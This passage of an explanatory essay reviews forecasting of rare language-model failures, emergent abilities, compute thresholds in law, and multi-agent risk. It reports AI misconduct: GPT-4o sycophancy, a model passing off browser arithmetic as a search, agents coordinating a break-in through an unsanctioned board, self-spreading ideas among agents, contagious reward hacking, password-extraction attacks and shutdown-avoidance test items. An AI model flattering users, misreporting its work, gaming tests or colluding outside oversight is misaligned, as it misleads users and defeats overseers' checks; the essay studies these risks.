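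Ehrlich's forecast is harder to classify. The danger was real, since there might have been far more famine without new wheat and more fertiliser. But he predicted mass starvation even if governments acted, and India had bought the seed two years before his book appeared. Others who saw the same danger believed they could reduce it, and the harvests of the following years proved them right.

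## Rare failures of language models over billions of queries

More than a billion people use language models, and together send billions of queries a day. Before release, developers usually test a model for a particular kind of harm with only hundreds or thousands of queries. By the rule of three, 1,000 harmless answers cannot rule out a failure rate of 0.3%. According to *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026), models are now used so widely that events nobody saw during development are likely to become prominent after release.

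### Measuring near misses

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, proposed a way to forecast rare failures from a test in which none occurs. Their method relies on language models choosing words partly at random, so that the same query can produce different answers. The probability that a query produces the unwanted behaviour, which they call the elicitation probability, p, is much more informative than whether one answer shows it, because p measures how close the model came to failing.

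A tester can estimate p by asking the same query many times and counting the bad answers, but this takes a lot of compute. Calculating the model's probability of giving one particular bad answer takes only a single pass through the model. Jones and colleagues mostly used this shortcut, which leaves out every other wording of the same harmful answer.

They then convert each probability into a score:

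ψ = −log(−log p)

The logarithms are natural. The score is strongly negative when p is close to zero, equals 0 when p is about 37%, and keeps rising as p approaches 1.

### Extending a straight line

Let Q be the score that one query in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that, among the worst queries, Q and the logarithm of n lie roughly on a straight line:

log(1/n) = aQ + b

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line to larger n. Since log(1/n) is the same as −log n, rearranging gives

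Q = −(log n + b) / a

The slope a is negative, so Q rises as n grows. The paper prints log n − b in this formula, which appears to be a sign error. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) has log n + b.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the worst 1 in 100 has a p of 1.1% and the worst 1 in 1,000 has a p of 6.6%. Their scores are −1.5 and −1.0. The line through these two points has a = −4.6 and b = −11.5, so each tenfold increase in the number of queries adds 0.5 to the worst query's score.

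| One query in | Score | Probability of the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | −1.5 | 1.1% |
| 1,000 (measured) | −1.0 | 6.6% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | −0.5 | 19% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 0 | 37% |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 0.5 | 55% |

No query in the test was likely to trigger the behaviour, but the line predicts that the worst query in 100,000 would trigger it more than a third of the time. The formula would give over 99% with the sign as printed.

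Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, is the reason to expect a straight line. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many random values follows one of only three kinds of distribution, including the Gumbel distribution. For a Gumbel distribution with location μ and scale β, the share of values above x is 1 − exp(−e^(−(x−μ)/β)). For large x this is close to e^(−(x−μ)/β), whose logarithm is −x/β + μ/β, a straight line with slope −1/β.

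Jones and colleagues have only a loose argument for why the scores should follow this kind and not one of the other two. A model's average error falls regularly with longer training, and searching more queries for the worst one is a little like training for longer. The case for the line therefore depends mainly on how well it fits the data.

The same line also gives forecasts of the share of queries whose p exceeds some level, such as 50%, and of the chance of at least one bad answer if users ask each query once. That chance is 1 − (1−p₁)(1−p₂)…(1−pₙ), and it can be high even if no single query is dangerous.

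### How accurate the forecasts were

For the main experiment, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries on each of 19 subjects, all attempts to obtain information about dangerous chemicals or biological agents. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to make forecasts for four Claude models, then checked the forecasts against separate sets of 10,000 to 90,000 queries.

The forecast for the worst query was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. For forecasts that used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000, the share was 86%. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average and the 72% cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by more than three orders of magnitude on average. In absolute terms, however, the average error was less than 2 percentage points, because most of the probabilities were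 tiny.

Jones and colleagues compared their method with a simpler one that fits a normal distribution, or bell curve, to all the test scores. The simpler method's average error was 2.4 orders of magnitude, and it underestimated the worst query in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for their method. An underestimate is more dangerous than an overestimate because it may lead a developer to release an unsafe model. The bell curve depends mostly on ordinary queries, and the worst queries may not follow the same pattern.

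A second experiment involved no attempt at misuse. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 sets of instructions that made a model an assistant for different kinds of work. They then gave it multiple-choice questions in which one option meant seeking power, avoiding being switched off or copying itself elsewhere. In the tests where the model had never favoured the bad option, the forecast of the highest probability it would give that option was off by 14 percentage points on average, compared with 18 for the simpler method. That is a small advantage, and a model's choice between two written options may not match what it does in real work.

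Using only the ten highest scores makes the forecast sensitive to chance. In the worked example, suppose the worst query in 1,000 had scored −1.1 (a p of 5.0%) instead of −1.0 (6.6%). The forecast for the worst query in 100,000 would fall from 37% to 26%. With a score of −0.9 (8.5%), it would rise to 48%. A line fitted to ten points is less sensitive to chance than a line through two, but in a test of 1,000 queries all ten still come from the top 1%.

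Jones and colleagues extended their lines by at most three orders of magnitude, because checking a longer forecast would have required millions or billions of queries. They expect the method to work at larger scales too, but they had no data on whether the line stays straight over the six orders of magnitude from 1,000 test queries to a billion.

### Queries of a kind the test did not contain

The method also assumes that users will send the same kinds of query as the testers did, only more of them. Schwarzer and Niekum tested the method on real queries labelled as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of conversations with chatbots. For each query, they calculated the probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast for the worst query was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside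 a model). In an example they chose because the error was large, a forecast from 250 queries was too low by a factor of about 60 for the worst of 2,050 others.

In Jones's main experiment, by contrast, the forecasts were more often too high. Schwarzer and Niekum's analysis allows for errors in both directions. The method treats the highest score in a test of 1,000 as a one-in-1,000 score, but on a logarithmic scale it is rarer than that on average. This makes the line too steep, so forecasts tend to be too high. They are too low if the scores of the worst queries rise faster than a straight line, or if the test lacks some rare and dangerous kind of query.

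Schwarzer and Niekum designed an experiment to show what happens when a test leaves out one kind of query. They told a model to keep a password secret, then sent it messages designed to extract the password. About 0.32% of the messages contained text that an algorithm had optimised to do this. At that rate, a test of 44 messages has an 87% chance of containing none of the optimised ones, while a set of 891 has a 94% chance of containing at least one. A line fitted only to the ordinary messages contains no information about the optimised ones, however it is fitted. The uncertainty studies of ozone loss had a similar weakness, because every run left out the same reactions.

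As a remedy, they trained the model so that forecasts from small tests would match its worst behaviour in larger ones, which reduced the squared error in the password experiment by a factor of about 60. They caution that a model trained to lower a risk score may lower it without becoming safer. The training also covered the same kinds of message as the final test, so the result does not show that it would help with kinds nobody had thought of.

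### Asking the same question many times

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that forecasting can show when rare failures might start to appear but does not give a precise probability for a particular failure. In April 2026, Angell, Singhal and colleagues at New York University and Columbia published a way to estimate such probabilities directly, in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They first gave 313 harmful requests to five fairly small models and recorded each model's answer when it always chose the most likely next word. Then they had each model choose words at random in the usual way and collected 10,000 answers to every request. The table gives the share of requests that led to at least one harmful answer.

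| Model | One answer, likeliest words | 10,000 random answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Another language model judged which answers were harmful. If it mislabeled one in 10,000 harmless answers as harmful, then with 10,000 answers per request, a perfectly safe model would appear to give at least one harmful answer to 63% of requests. If the judge errs equally often with every model, the result for Olmo-3-7B implies that these errors could account for at most about 18% of requests, so most of the increase for the two Llama models and Qwen is real.

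To avoid collecting 10,000 answers each time, Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They altered the model's internal workings to make an unsafe version that gives harmful answers much more often. They then collected answers from the unsafe version and weighted each one by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe version. A harmful answer that is 1,000 times more likely in the unsafe version therefore counts as a thousandth of an answer. The average weight over all the answers, with harmless ones counted as zero, estimates the original model's failure rate.

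Angell and colleagues' method needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than plain sampling. It could estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000 from 500 answers, whereas 500 answers from the original model would include an average of only 0.05 harmful ones.

Researchers also had another model reword each request in 25 ways without trying to trick the system. Rewording often changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one question about spreading hostility to foreigners, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated probability of answering harmfully rose from about one in 8 million to 28% with the wording most likely to produce a harmful answer. A tester who tries one wording therefore learns little about how the model will respond when a million people ask the same thing in their own words.

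Angell and colleagues also used their estimates to forecast the worst case among new queries, and the forecasts agreed well with what they found. But this was an easy test. They randomly split 7,725 reworded requests, using 30% to make the forecast and 70% to check it, so they extrapolated by a factor of only about two. Different wordings of the same request probably also ended up in both groups.

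Importance sampling needs access to the model's internal workings, which companies rarely give to outsiders. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) describe a method that needs only the model's answers in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*. They start with random queries, keep those with the worst results, generate variations on them and repeat. If each round keeps the worst tenth, four rounds reach results with a probability of one in 10,000. With as few as 200 queries, they measured how often models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 produce extremely long answers. But they generated the queries with a formula, and they say the resulting probabilities do not show how often the behaviour would occur in real use.

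### A small share of a very large number of users

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that about 0.15% of the people who used ChatGPT in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so the Australian Psychological Society put the numbers at 1.2 million and 560,000 people. The two groups may overlap.

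A trial with 1,000 users would be expected to include one or two people in the first group. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, and the same share of them would be 750,000 people.

These figures do not measure harm caused by ChatGPT. Many people have suicidal thoughts, so any service with hundreds of millions of users will reach many of them, and some may have found the conversation helpful. To estimate the harm, researchers would need to know how often ChatGPT responded badly and what would have happened to the same people without it. One family alleges that ChatGPT guided a teenager to take his own life, but the weekly shares don't show how often such things happen.

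In OpenAI's test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, the updated model met the company's standards 91% of the time, compared with 77% for the previous version. The remaining 9% should not be applied to all 1.2 million people, because OpenAI chose conversations that were likely to go badly. OpenAI also reported that inadequate responses had become about 65% less common in real use, but it did not give the rate. If the rate were 1%, about 12,000 people a week would receive an inadequate response.

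The shares are also uncertain, because rare events are hard to count accurately. Suppose 1.5 users in 1,000 show these signs, and a detector finds all of them but also wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the other users. It would flag about 2.5 users in 1,000, and two in five of those flags would be wrong. OpenAI says it has to accept some false positives because a stricter detector would miss too many people in danger. It also warns that its estimates may change considerably as its methods improve.

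### The flattering GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, that made it much more sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April the company could see something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

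The update generally did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small number of users who tried it in a trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that its behaviour felt "slightly off", but OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, and the company decided to trust the users. In Fortune (2025), the former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler pointed out that the company's guidelines for its models had a section against sycophancy.

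OpenAI thinks several changes combined to make GPT‑4o sycophantic, although each had looked beneficial by itself. One of them trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to approve of answers that agree with them, so this rewarded flattery and weakened the main training signal that had limited it. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

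Unlike the rare failures that Jones and Angell studied, the flattery was common enough for users to notice within days, so the trial almost certainly contained many examples of it. The trial measured whether people liked the answers, and they did. A trial with a thousand times as many users would have produced the same misleading result with greater statistical confidence. Scale mattered mainly because OpenAI released the update to a service with 500 million weekly users, which exposed many people before anyone corrected the mistake.

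OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and would allow concerns about a model's behaviour to block a release even when the metrics looked good. The second change is probably more useful for problems nobody has written a test for, because only the expert testers had noticed a warning sign.

### Replaying past conversations

OpenAI has since developed a method that tests a new model on a much wider range of real use. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes the method. OpenAI takes past conversations with an older model, removes identifying details and the last answer, and has the new model answer instead. Other AI systems then check the new answers for known and new kinds of misbehaviour. The study used about 1.3 million conversations. OpenAI says the search would have found the one new kind of misbehaviour that appeared in the releases studied,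 in which a model used its web browser as a calculator and presented this as a search.

For known kinds of misbehaviour, the predicted rate typically differed from the real one by a factor of 1.5. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the full paper by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, reports more mixed results. Where a rate changed by at least half, the method correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's existing tests. Across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4, however, it did no better on average than assuming that the rates would not change. Its largest error was a factor of 21, for the same calculator trick, mostly because the simulated tools did not behave like the real ones.

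Replaying conversations does not reliably detect very rare failures. OpenAI says the method cannot be expected to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. On a service that handled a billion messages a day, a failure at that rate would happen 5,000 times a day. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a run of a million, so OpenAI still has testers search for such failures deliberately. Jones and colleagues note that a deliberate search can find failures too rare to occur in practice, and can miss others by covering the wrong places.

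## Abilities and failures that appear as models grow

Replaying conversations tests a model that already exists. Developers also want to know what a larger model will be able to do before they pay to train it, and governments want to know before anyone can misuse it. Here the growing quantity is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations it takes to train a model. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, took about 3 × 10^23 operations. Recent laws apply special rules to models trained with more than 10^25 or 10^26.

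A language model predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. As training compute grows, the model's predictions improve and its loss falls along a smooth curve, which holds over more than seven orders of magnitude of scale. The abilities a model will have at a given loss have been much harder to forecast.

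### Abilities missing from small models

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) lists dozens of abilities that smaller models lacked and larger ones had. One test asked models to add and subtract three-digit numbers and multiply two-digit ones. GPT-3 models scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of compute, then improved sharply at about 2 × 10^22 operations. Google's LaMDA models improved sharply only at about 10^23.

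A small model's failure was poor evidence that a larger one would also fail. The largest GPT-3 did no better than chance at deciding whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and its developers suspected that the model's design was the cause. Google's PaLM later beat chance with about eight times the compute and no major change in design. Some training methods also failed on small models but worked on larger ones. Training models to follow written instructions made those with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks, but it helped a model with 68 billion.

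Wei and colleagues warned that the scales at which these abilities appeared were not fixed, because better training data might produce the same ability with less compute. Other researchers soon taught smaller models of a different type to follow instructions.

### How scoring can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jumps came mainly from how researchers scored the answers. Suppose a task takes L steps, a model gets each step right with probability p, and the errors are independent. The model then completes the task with probability p^L. The table gives the results for 20 steps.

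| Accuracy per step | Success on the whole task | Average attempts per success |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.08% | 1,250 |
| 80% | 1% | 87 |
| 90% | 12% | 8 |
| 95% | 36% | 2.8 |
| 99% | 82% | 1.2 |

As models grow, their accuracy on each step of a long task may rise steadily, while their success rate on the whole task stays near zero and then climbs steeply. A small test exaggerates this effect. If a model gets each step right 70% of the time, a test of 100 such tasks would probably record no successes, because the true success rate is too low for a test of that size to detect.

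Schaeffer and colleagues tested GPT-3 models of different sizes on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit ones. As the models grew, the ability appeared suddenly if an answer counted only when every digit was right, but performance improved smoothly if the researchers counted the wrong digits in the same answers. With a larger test, even the smallest models scored above chance on the strict measure.

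"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" (2023) examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests from many contributors. Over 92% of the abilities that other researchers had labelled emergent there appeared under one of two scoring rules. One gives a mark only if the model's answer matches the expected text exactly. The other, for multiple-choice questions, gives a mark only if the model rates the correct option highest.

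Wei and colleagues had already noticed that exact matching could hide gradual progress, but they doubted that this fully explained the jumps, which also occurred in tests where the model only had to choose between options. Schaeffer's group scored such tests by how much probability the model gave to the correct option, and the jumps they tested in LaMDA disappeared.

This explains many jumps well, but the jumps can still be harmful. Breaking into a computer, like writing a working program, requires every step to be right. A model can be dangerous well before it is reliable, though, because an attacker who can check the result can keep trying. At 90% accuracy per step, the attacker needs about eight attempts on average.

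*The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, reports that GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser in an offline test, for about $1,000 each (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). The model, which anyone can download, worked out the weaknesses from security fixes that had not yet reached users. The same approach failed against Chrome, though Epoch thinks a stronger model or better instructions might succeed. A count of successful attacks on Chrome would be zero even if the model had come close.

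The practical lesson from Schaeffer's argument is to measure the steps as well as the whole task, since the steps can show progress much earlier. Forecasting success on the whole task from those measurements is harder, because the steps of real tasks are not independent. A model may notice and correct a mistake, or one mistake may spoil everything after it.

### Jumps that remain under gentler scoring

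Some jumps in ability remain when the scoring method changes. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) used the probability of the correct answer to score two standard tests, MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) and CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge). Scores on both still stayed flat and then rose.

Some tasks are also impossible for small models. A language model processes text through a series of layers, and *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that needs a minimum number of them. No scoring rule will show partial progress towards a full solution in a model with fewer layers. This is a true threshold, but the problem is artificial, and it is unclear how many useful or dangerous abilities resemble it.

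Chance can also make an ability appear to jump as models grow. Training starts from random numbers, and *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compares models that differ only in those numbers. On tasks with longer inputs than the models had seen in training, most models did either well or badly, with few in between. If a small model does badly and the next size up does well, the ability seems to emerge suddenly, but with other random numbers the same sizes can show smooth improvement. A developer who can afford to train only one model of the largest size cannot tell whether a jump came from the model's size or from chance.

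### Forecasting an ability before it appears

The usual method has two stages. Forecasters first predict a larger model's loss from its compute, which works well, and then predict its abilities from its loss. In the best case, a test score y follows

y = a·e^(cx) + b

where x measures how badly the model predicts a sample of text kept out of its training, and a, b and c come from smaller models.

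In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reexamined data from an earlier study of 46 tasks to see how often performance scales predictably. Scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 tasks (39%). On the other 28, scores fell as models improved, rose and fell, jumped, or showed no clear trend.

Small differences between experiments also mattered. CommonsenseQA scores rose and fell in one study but followed a clean curve in another, which differed in details such as the number of answer choices. Scores on a set of yes-or-no questions showed no trend in one study because its models were too similar in loss. The 39% comes from one set of models and tasks, so it is not a general success rate, but it means that a forecaster has to show that the curve holds for a particular task before relying on it. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) adds that loss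 is a good guide to ability only if the training data stay the same, and that better scoring reduces irregular results without eliminating them.

A curve is no help if every existing model scores at chance level. Snell and colleagues proposed a method for this case that relies on fine-tuning, which is extra training on examples of the task. Fine-tuning makes an ability appear in weaker models, and more examples make it appear in weaker models still. For a given number of examples, they modelled the score as

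score = A·max(E − L, 0) + B

where L is the model's loss, B is roughly the score from guessing, A is how fast the score rises, and E is the loss at which the ability appears. This has the same shape as the formula for an overloaded sink. They measured how E changes with the number of examples D and fitted

E = k(log D)^α + C

Finally, the researchers extended this curve down to the handful of examples a user might include in a query, to forecast the loss at which a model without fine-tuning will acquire the ability.

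The method was tested on four abilities that were absent or nearly absent in a model with 3 billion parameters but present in versions with 7 and 13 billion. All four forecasts came within 0.1 of the true loss. With the later stages of the small model's training left out, the method could still forecast performance on MMLU from 4.3 times less compute than the ability needed to appear, and on school mathematics problems from 3.9 times less. For grammar judgements and CommonsenseQA, the factors were only 2.3 and 1.9.

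Even the best of these is well under one order of magnitude. OpenAI has forecast performance across a thousandfold increase in compute, but only for tasks where smaller models already had some success.

An error of 0.1 in the loss can also mean a large error in model size. Snell and colleagues forecast when successors to Meta's Llama 2 would begin to solve a set of hard programming problems. The largest Llama 2, with 70 billion parameters, solved 0.16% of them. The researchers predicted that real progress would start at a loss 0.15 lower, which they converted to about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. They had no such model to check the forecast against. At that scale, an error of 0.1 in the loss would change the predicted model size by a factor of two or three.

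A third approach compares many models from different developers. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) estimates the near-best performance that models reach with a given amount of compute. This is more useful than the average for judging danger, because developers who start with similar compute get very different results from later training.

Outsiders often do not know how much compute was used to train the leading models. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) therefore uses release dates and Elo ratings, which rank models by how often people prefer their answers in direct comparisons. Forecasts from release dates assume that the industry will keep improving at its recent pace. The paper notes that its forecasts might be more accurate if they accounted for the compute a model uses while answering.

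### New models that beat the trend

Combining many tests into one index smooths out jumps in single abilities. The Epoch Capabilities Index does this, and Epoch AI fits a straight line through the scores of models that set a new record. The line has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. Based on data up to 1 September 2026, the projected score for mid-November was 168, with a 90% range of about 164.5 to 174.

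On 9 November Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174, at the very top of the range and about five months ahead of the line. Bogaart and colleagues caution that it is "just one data point", and one new record in 20 should exceed such a range by chance. Epoch had also changed its scoring method since September, which moved scores by about one point on average. Some scores moved further. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had 166 in Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, but 169 by November. Part of the apparent jump may therefore come from the measurement.

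A much clearer break came in late 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which learn to work through a problem at length before answering. Until then the index had risen by about 6 points a year. Extending that trend to December 2024 gives 134, with an upper limit of 139, but o1 scored almost 143, which put it more than a year ahead. Extending the trend to November 2026 gives about 146, which is 28 points too low. The trend fitted the earlier data well, but those data contained no information about a new way of training.

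An index can also hide large differences between abilities. According to Lee, GPT-6 Astra scored 170 in mathematics but only 164 in software engineering, where the older Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. A record score also does not mean that a model can do a whole job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models, including the two with the highest index scores, on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

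### Failures that get worse with scale

Larger models do worse than smaller ones at some tasks, which researchers call inverse scaling. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains this with a test called hindsight neglect. The model reads several stories about people who accept a bet, each followed by a verdict on whether the decision was sensible. In these examples, every sensible bet wins and every foolish one loses. The last story describes a foolish bet that wins. A model that has learned from the examples to judge by the result wrongly calls this bet sensible, and larger models learned this rule more readily.

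The trend later reversed, and GPT-4 answered such questions correctly in 2023. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) distinguishes tasks that keep getting worse with scale from those that get worse and then recover. A tester who sees only the first part of the curve cannot tell which kind of task it is. Results that worsen across three model sizes are a reason to test the next size, but only weak evidence that it will do worse still.

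More recent examples depend heavily on the prompt. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) reports inverse scaling on 7.7% of its benchmark problems, where small models were right 66.1% of the time and large ones 41.5%. Part of this gap comes from selection, since these are by definition the problems on which small models did better. But the pattern appeared in four model families, including Llama models from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. The paper attributes it to prompting, because instructions to answer briefly could reverse the ranking.

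*On the Limits of Scale* (2026), a study of models that handle both images and text, found 375 cases in which a smaller model beat a larger one on some type of question, often one about spatial relations across several images. When the researchers told both models to reason step by step, the smaller model's typical lead fell from eight questions to zero. The larger model did better in 101 cases, but the smaller one still led by at least five questions in 96, about a quarter of the total. Some of the shift toward the larger model would probably have happened with any new instructions, because the researchers had picked cases in which the smaller model was ahead.

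Most of the mistakes that appear on tests as models grow are not dangerous in themselves. They matter for safety because developers often try a safeguard or training method on a small model first, and the result, good or bad, may not carry over to the large one.

### Training compute as a legal trigger

Nobody can reliably forecast which abilities a larger model will have, so legislators have used scale to decide which models need extra scrutiny. The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, and a developer can argue that a model above it should be exempt.

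California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its training-compute threshold at 10^26 operations. So does New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027. Both laws place their main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

The best argument for a compute trigger is that it works before anyone knows what to test for, because a developer can calculate the figure before training begins. Large training runs are also hard to hide. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a run of 10^26 operations keeps about 29,000 chips busy for 100 days. Because so much compute is expensive, the rule does not affect small companies or most university researchers. The EU's limit is about 30 times the compute used to train GPT-3 and four times that used to train PaLM, so both laws were aimed at models larger than any that Wei and colleagues studied.

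The main objection to compute limits is that developers can get more ability from the same amount of compute every year. If better methods halve the compute needed for a given ability each year, then after a little over three years, matching a model that just exceeded California's limit of 10^26 operations would take only 10^25. Better data has a similar effect. Snell and colleagues compared two series of models that differed only in their training data, and the series with better data acquired abilities earlier.

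Developers can also add abilities after the main training. *Prescriptive Scaling* points out that this later training can greatly change what a model does without changing the compute used in the main training. California's law counts the developer's later training towards the total, but not the compute that users spend running the finished model. An attacker who makes eight attempts at a 20-step task, or lets the model reason for longer on each one, gets more out of the model without bringing it closer to the legal limit.

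These objections are strong if the limit is meant to separate safe models from dangerous ones, but weaker if it only selects models for closer examination. Even then, legislators have to revise the limit as methods improve. Lowering it would select more harmless models, while leaving it unchanged would leave more capable ones unexamined.

### Developers' own capability thresholds

The leading developers also set thresholds for what a model can do. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the "High" level if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and the "Critical" level if it could open up new ones. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a model at the High level, and while it is still developing one at the Critical level. Google DeepMind has similar thresholds,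 called Critical Capability Levels.

A capability threshold is based on the danger itself, so better algorithms and later training do not make it obsolete. But it depends on tests that reveal everything the model can do. A test that counts only complete successes may show almost nothing until shortly before the model crosses the threshold. Testers can get earlier warning by scoring each step and by fine-tuning the model on the task. Evaluators reported in late 2026 that newer models increasingly solve hard problems without showing their reasoning, which makes it harder to see how close a model came to succeeding.

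Developers must also decide how often to test. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, called for new tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that accounts for better algorithms. Snell and colleagues could forecast across about a fourfold increase in their best two cases, and about a twofold increase in the other two. A developer who waited for a tenfold increase, the gap between the European and Californian limits, would have gone beyond the forecasting range in all four cases.

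California's law places its main duties on developers whose compute and revenue exceed set thresholds. Those developers must publish the capability thresholds they use to identify catastrophic risks.

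## Harms that depend on the number of interacting AI agents

Companies are training larger models and also running more of them at once as agents, which are AI systems that use tools, such as a web browser, to carry out tasks over many steps. Agents increasingly work in groups, where they read each other's messages, build on each other's files and share budgets. Most safety tests still examine one agent at a time. Even when repeated many times, these tests will miss any behavior that an agent shows only after seeing what other agents do.

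Large groups of agents have coordinated outside planned experiments. In July 2026, OpenAI agents coordinated a break-in at the AI company Hugging Face through an unsanctioned message board that about 1,200 of them used, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report for the evaluation organisation METR.

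### The spreading threshold

Suppose an agent picks up a bad habit, such as cheating on a test, and passes it to R others on average, who each pass it to R more. As with satellite breakups, one case leads to 1/(1−R) in total if R is below 1. If R is above 1, the habit may still die out early by chance, but otherwise it spreads until most of the agents it reaches already have it. In a large group whose members mix freely, the share z that ends up with the habit satisfies

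z = 1 − e^(−Rz)

where e^(−Rz) is the chance that an agent never catches it.

| R | Share of the group that ends up with the habit, unless it dies out early |
|---|---|
| 1.1 | 18% |
| 1.5 | 58% |
| 2 | 80% |

R is the number of other agents that each agent meets, multiplied by the probability p that a meeting passes the habit on. Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mind Viruses* that the habit therefore spreads widely if each agent meets more than 1/p others. They studied ideas designed to make agents pass them on, including among agents whose conversation history was erased after every meeting. Agents passed the idea on in 55% of attempts if they had stored it in a file they read automatically at the start of each session, and in 17% if they had stored it in other files. By the 1/p rule, the idea needs about two meetings per agent to keep spreading in the first case and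 about six in the second.

The spread of these ideas also depends on the model, and some models refused to pass them on at all. A short warning in an agent's instructions made it almost immune. Papadopoulos and colleagues also looked at Moltbook, a social network for agents, and found several attempts to spread such ideas but no sign that any had been very successful.

Adding agents raises R only if it gives each agent more contacts. If every agent has six neighbours, R is the same in a group of 100 as in a group of a million. But if all N agents read one shared record, each can influence N−1 others, and R = p(N−1). Suppose p is 0.1%. With 100 agents, R is about 0.1 and one case leads to 1.1 in total, so a tester would see almost no spread. With 500 agents, one case leads to about two. With 2,000, R is 2 and the habit can reach 80% of the agents. This would be a true threshold in the number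 of agents. Like square-law harm, it depends on all the agents being able to meet. It also assumes that p stays the same as the record grows, but p may fall, because an agent with 2,000 entries to read may pay less attention to each.

Groups often consist of copies of one model, which tend to make the same choice in the same situation. A habit that one copy picks up is therefore likely to suit the others. Copies can also interfere with each other. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes groups of nine agents that divided jobs among themselves. Groups running a model called Sol completed an average of 5.1 jobs when all nine agents had the same number in their instructions, and 7.3 when each had a different number. Gemini improved similarly, but Haiku made the same choice regardless of the numbers.

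### Cheating that passes between neighbours

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) measured how readily agents copy a cheat. Its 17 preregistered experiments used 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round. The agents had to solve programming problems that each included one incorrect test, which every correct solution failed. They were told not to bypass the tests and to report any task they could not complete.

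Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' code, which an automatic check marked as accepted if it passed the tests. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those whose record contained only honest work. Most of the effect came from the first example. With GPT-4.1, one accepted cheat raised the rate from 9% to 86%, and two more raised it only to 94%. When an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated. But Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases when it saw an accepted cheat.

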